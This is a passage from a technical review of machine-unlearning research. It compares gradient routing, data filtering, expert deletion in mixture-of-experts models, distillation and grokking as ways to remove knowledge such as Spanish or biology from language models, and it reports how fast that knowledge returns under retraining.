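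Shilov and colleagues checked this in a model trained on English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget set. They switched off all masking and measured each gradient relative to the size of the parameters. Spanish text mostly updated the reserved parameters, and English text mostly updated the ordinary ones. But the ordinary parameters received only slightly larger updates from English than from Spanish. The size of the updates therefore can't fully explain why so little Spanish ends up there, and Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of the updates matters too.

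### Removing Spanish and removing biology

The bilingual corpus contained 1.2 billion tokens of simple children's stories in English and their Spanish translations. Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model, reserving one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer for Spanish. They varied the share of Spanish texts left unlabelled. Filtering removed Spanish well when the labels were perfect but got worse quickly when even a few texts were missed. SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering at every error rate above zero.

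They express the remaining knowledge as leakage. With 20 percent of the Spanish unlabelled, the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was 0.7 percent. Leakage stayed between 0.5 and 2 percent with up to 40 percent unlabelled. Smaller models, down to 8 million parameters, leaked more. SGTM also did somewhat worse on English than filtering did. With 1 percent of the Spanish unlabelled, its final loss on English was about what the filtered model had reached after 80 percent of its training.

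In the more realistic experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. The forget set was biology, 3.7 percent of the text, and the labels came from Wikipedia's topic classifier. They added no labeling errors, but biology also appears in articles with other labels. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

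The table shows how much of an unfiltered model's training compute could be removed with the model still matching each method. For example, 5 percent means that the unfiltered model would match the method if trained with 95 percent of its compute.

| Method | Related subjects (%) | General knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 7 | −10 |
| Strict filter | 67 | −15 |
| SGTM | 38 | 5 |

The filters improve general knowledge because the freed compute goes to training on other articles. SGTM's penalty on general knowledge is 5 percent, though the paper also reports 6 percent. On biology, the loss is 99 percent with SGTM and 95 and 96 percent with the two filters.

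Absorption probably explains both SGTM's stronger removal of biology and much of its 38 percent loss on related subjects. Biology in a medical article updates the reserved parameters even though the article has no biology label, but some of the medicine may update them too. SGTM still removed more biology than either filter at any given level of related knowledge.

Even before deletion, the model was only as good at biology as an unfiltered model after 15 percent of the compute. Few parameters could learn from the labelled articles, so much of the knowledge that SGTM "removed" had never entered the model. Shilov and colleagues also tried a looser version, which reserved four times as many neurons and let biology data update the word embeddings and the MLP output matrices. Its compute loss on biology was 30 percent before deletion and 88 percent after. This version removes less, but it is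 better evidence that training can put knowledge in a chosen place and deletion can then remove it.

### How long the biology takes to return

Shilov and colleagues then retrained all of the parameters on an equal mix of biology and other text until the models predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model did. A model unlearned with RMU, the method that scrambles hidden states, needed about 50 steps. The SGTM model and the strictly filtered model each needed 350, and the weakly filtered one needed 325. At 260,000 biology tokens per step, 350 steps amount to about 92 million tokens, roughly two-thirds of the biology in the original corpus, so an attacker has to teach the subject almost from the beginning.

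A model with less general knowledge might also relearn more slowly. To check this, the researchers also retrained earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, chosen to match SGTM's general knowledge. SGTM still took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered model. But its loss on biology fell faster in the first steps, so deletion may have left some knowledge that was easy to restore.

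For small models, this is strong evidence that deletion can last about as well as never having trained on the labelled texts, if training has first confined the knowledge. It is little evidence about masks on ordinarily trained models, where the weights that hold the knowledge may also serve other purposes. SGTM also trains the rest of the network to work without the reserved part, which a mask applied after training cannot do. Shilov and colleagues did not compare deletion with an unlearning objective applied to the same reserved parameters, so the experiment does not separate the effect of where the model was changed from the effect of how it was changed.

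Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, came closer to such a test. They trained six models on the Wikipedia task, varying the share of training steps that used SGTM from none to all. They then applied three ordinary unlearning methods, which had no information about where the reserved parameters were, instead of deleting those parameters. For the same rise in loss on biology, the models with the most separation had about four times less damage on retained text with weighted gradient ascent and with RMU. With the third method, which pushes the weights away from their original values, the advantage was only 1.3 times, and the error margins overlapped.

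Separating knowledge during training can thus make a later update more precise, even if nobody specifies which part of the model the unlearning method should change. However, models trained with SGTM contain less biology knowledge before unlearning, so the same rise in loss may not mean that the same amount of knowledge was removed. Wybitul and colleagues also ran no relearning test.

### When filtering is enough

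Data filtering doesn't require reserving part of the model or unlearning anything, and in the Wikipedia experiment its effect lasted about as well as SGTM's while improving general knowledge. But it depends on accurate labels. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that finds 98 percent of the relevant texts, but only 44 percent of what it flags is relevant, so filtering with it removes over 8 percent of the training data. Developers who want several versions of a model, each lacking different knowledge, also have to train each one separately.

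Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested gradient routing on this problem at a larger scale. Their method, GRAM, adds a small MLP module to every layer for each special subject. They trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on a special subject always updated that subject's module and updated the shared parameters half the time on average. Switching modules on and off gave five versions of the model that closely matched five models trained separately on filtered data, using a fifth of the training compute.

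LoRA adapters, a simpler method, did about as well as gradient routing when labels were accurate and no more than one special subject was switched on at a time. The researchers trained a model on general text alone, froze it, and added an adapter for each subject. Gradient routing's modules worked just as well when several were switched on together, while the adapters generally did worse in combination. Gradient routing also removed more when half of the training data had no labels. With GRAM, the models performed as well on the subjects they were supposed to lack as an unfiltered model 60 percent of the way through its training, compared with 85 percent for either filtering or adapters. The 60 percent figure does not mean that most of the subject remained, because general language skills help to predict specialist text. In a separate experiment on children's stories with accurate labels,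 filtered models still reached 65 percent on a topic they had never seen.

GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and for both methods the gap to an unfiltered model on removed subjects grew with model size. Roland and colleagues trained only one model per method at 2 billion parameters and above, and the 5-billion-parameter GRAM model did unexpectedly well on the subject it was meant to keep. Their relearning test used about half a million tokens per subject, a much weaker attack than the 92 million tokens in the SGTM experiment. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends the approach from knowledge to behaviour. During reinforcement learning, episodes with detected unwanted behaviour update only a removable adapter.

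### Moving knowledge after pretraining

Most developers already have a trained model, and its knowledge is not in a reserved place. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to move it there in three mixture-of-experts models with 26 to 35 billion parameters. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. The method, REX, has four steps:

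1. Find the eight experts in each layer that the router selects more often for hazardous text than for general text, and add copies of them as new experts.
2. Weaken the originals, then continue training. Hazardous text updates only the new experts, and general text updates only the old ones.
3. Train the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and general text elsewhere.
4. Delete the new experts, and use RMU to suppress what remains.

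The table shows percent accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where random guessing scores 25%. The researchers fine-tuned on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data, from which they had removed the life-science parts.

| Version | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| New experts deleted | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| RMU alone | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
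| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| RMU alone, then fine-tuned | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |
| Deleted, RMU, then fine-tuned | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| RMU, fine-tuned with the new experts in place, which are then deleted | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

Deletion alone left 65 to 84 percent of the accuracy above chance. On Intern-S2, SGTM's masking rule without the extra router training and other additions left even more, with accuracy at 68.4 percent. The choice of which experts to delete still mattered, because deleting the same number of old experts at random barely changed accuracy (from 79.4 to 78.9 percent). But training had moved only part of the knowledge, and RMU caused most of the forgetting in the finished model.

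Jin and colleagues present the last row as evidence that removal survives fine-tuning. In that row, a developer puts the new experts back, fine-tunes the full model and deletes them before release. Outsiders who download the public model don't have those experts, so the row above applies to them. There, accuracy rose by 22 to 35 points, even though the fine-tuning data contained no life-science sections. This suggests that RMU had only hidden much of the knowledge that deletion left behind. Deletion still helped, since accuracy ended about 16 points lower than with RMU alone, but the removal was far less durable than with SGTM, which controlled training from the start.

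### Copying the behaviour into a new model

Distillation avoids the problem of old weights by training a new model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) first unlearned a skill with gradient difference, RMU or a method that makes the model's predictions as uncertain as possible, then distilled the result into a student with random starting weights. The unwanted skill was Korean in one test and multiplication and division in another. The unlearned models regained these skills quickly under further training. The students behaved like their teachers but regained the skills substantially more slowly.

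A student is trained only on the teacher's outputs, so it does not acquire knowledge that unlearning has suppressed unless that knowledge still affects those outputs. The forgetting objective therefore only has to change the teacher's behaviour, and nobody needs to know where the knowledge was stored. However, distillation requires training another model. It also can't correct a teacher whose unlearning was incomplete or damaged other skills, because the student learns that behaviour too.

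### Training for longer

How long a model trains may also affect how well unlearning works. In grokking, a model first memorises its training data and only much later begins to do well on new examples. Liang and Li (2025), in *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*, compared unlearning before and after this change. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, saved an early checkpoint and one from around step 500,000, and made both forget some of the images in two classes. The table gives accuracy in percent for ResNet when the forget set was 15 percent of the images in those classes. SCRUB trains the model to agree with the original model on retained images and disagree with it on forgotten ones.

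| Method | Checkpoint | Forget images | Retained training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Early | 86.3 | 79.3 | 73.7 |
| None | Late | 100.0 | 100.0 | 80.7 |
| Gradient ascent | Early | 75.6 | 75.2 | 69.7 |
| Gradient ascent | Late | 70.9 | 81.0 | 80.4 |
| SCRUB | Early | 85.4 | 78.5 | 73.1 |
| SCRUB | Late | 79.5 | 89.7 | 81.9 |

After unlearning, the late checkpoint had lower accuracy on the forget images and higher accuracy on everything else. Liang and Li interpret this as better unlearning, but they don't compare either checkpoint with a model retrained without the forget images. The early checkpoint had memorised little, so such a model might also classify about 85 percent of the forget images correctly. The late checkpoint also lost more accuracy on the retained training images, 10 points with SCRUB and 19 with gradient ascent, compared with 1 and 4 for the early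 one. The late checkpoint's clearest benefit is that its accuracy on new images hardly changed.

They attribute the benefit to less overlap between what the model learns from the forget images and from the retain images. The cosine similarity between the forget and retain gradients was 0.999 at the early checkpoint and 0.426 at the late one. This agrees with the finding that shared directions cause much of the damage in unlearning. However, a classifier that gets every training image right has almost no gradient left, and the direction of the remaining gradient may depend on a few difficult images.

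The late checkpoint took five to six times as much training, and Liang and Li do not recommend training that long in practice. They used grokking to find which model properties make unlearning easier, and report that sharpness-aware minimisation achieves some of the benefits with less training.

Their language model, Phi-1.5, did not grok on TOFU as a whole, so they compared questions within one model. They called a question "locally grokked" if its loss barely fell after the twentieth of 100 epochs, and ungrokked if it fell by more than 0.5. When used to unlearn 50 questions, gradient ascent lowered extraction strength from 0.597 to 0.344 for locally grokked questions and to 0.518 for ungrokked ones. With NPO the figures were 0.360 and 0.554. The difference was smaller with RMU, at 0.560 and 0.586. Some questions were therefore easier to unlearn than others, but the comparison doesn't establish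 that grokking is the reason, because the questions that the model learned early may simply have been easier.

### Repeating a fact

In their experiment with invented biographies, Krishnan and colleagues also varied how often a model saw a fact. They included the biographies of one-sixth of the 10,000 people ten times as often, with the same facts in varied wording, and trained four models with 20 to 210 million parameters. They then made the models unlearn answers to questions about either these frequent people or an equally large group of rare ones. In the smallest model, gradient ascent cut accuracy on questions about employers to below 20 percent for both groups. When the model had to complete a biography instead, it still named the employer about 20 percentage points more often for the frequent people. The pattern was similar with SimNPO and in the larger models.

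The researchers also tested real facts in OLMo-7B, whose pretraining data are public. They counted how often a country and its capital, or a book and its author, appeared within 200 tokens of each other, and chose frequent facts that appeared at least 100 times as often as the rare ones. For the same loss of general ability, the model forgot the frequent facts less. Even when it stopped giving the right answer to a rephrased question, its ability to judge whether a proposed answer was true stayed at 99 percent or more of its original level. Famous countries and books differ from obscure ones in more than frequency, but the invented biographies rule out fame as the only explanation.

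Krishnan and colleagues' models learned faster about the people whose biographies appeared more often, yet those people were harder to unlearn. In Liang and Li's result on TOFU, the questions learned early were easier to unlearn. Repetition may explain the difference. Every TOFU question appears equally often, so a model learns some early because they are easy, whereas the frequent biographies gave Krishnan and colleagues' models many more updates on the same facts.

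Those additional updates could strengthen a single stored copy of a fact or create copies elsewhere in the network. If they create copies, a mask that covers only one location would work for rare facts but fail for frequent ones. Krishnan and colleagues let the whole model change and did not check where the facts were stored, so their experiments cannot show which happens.
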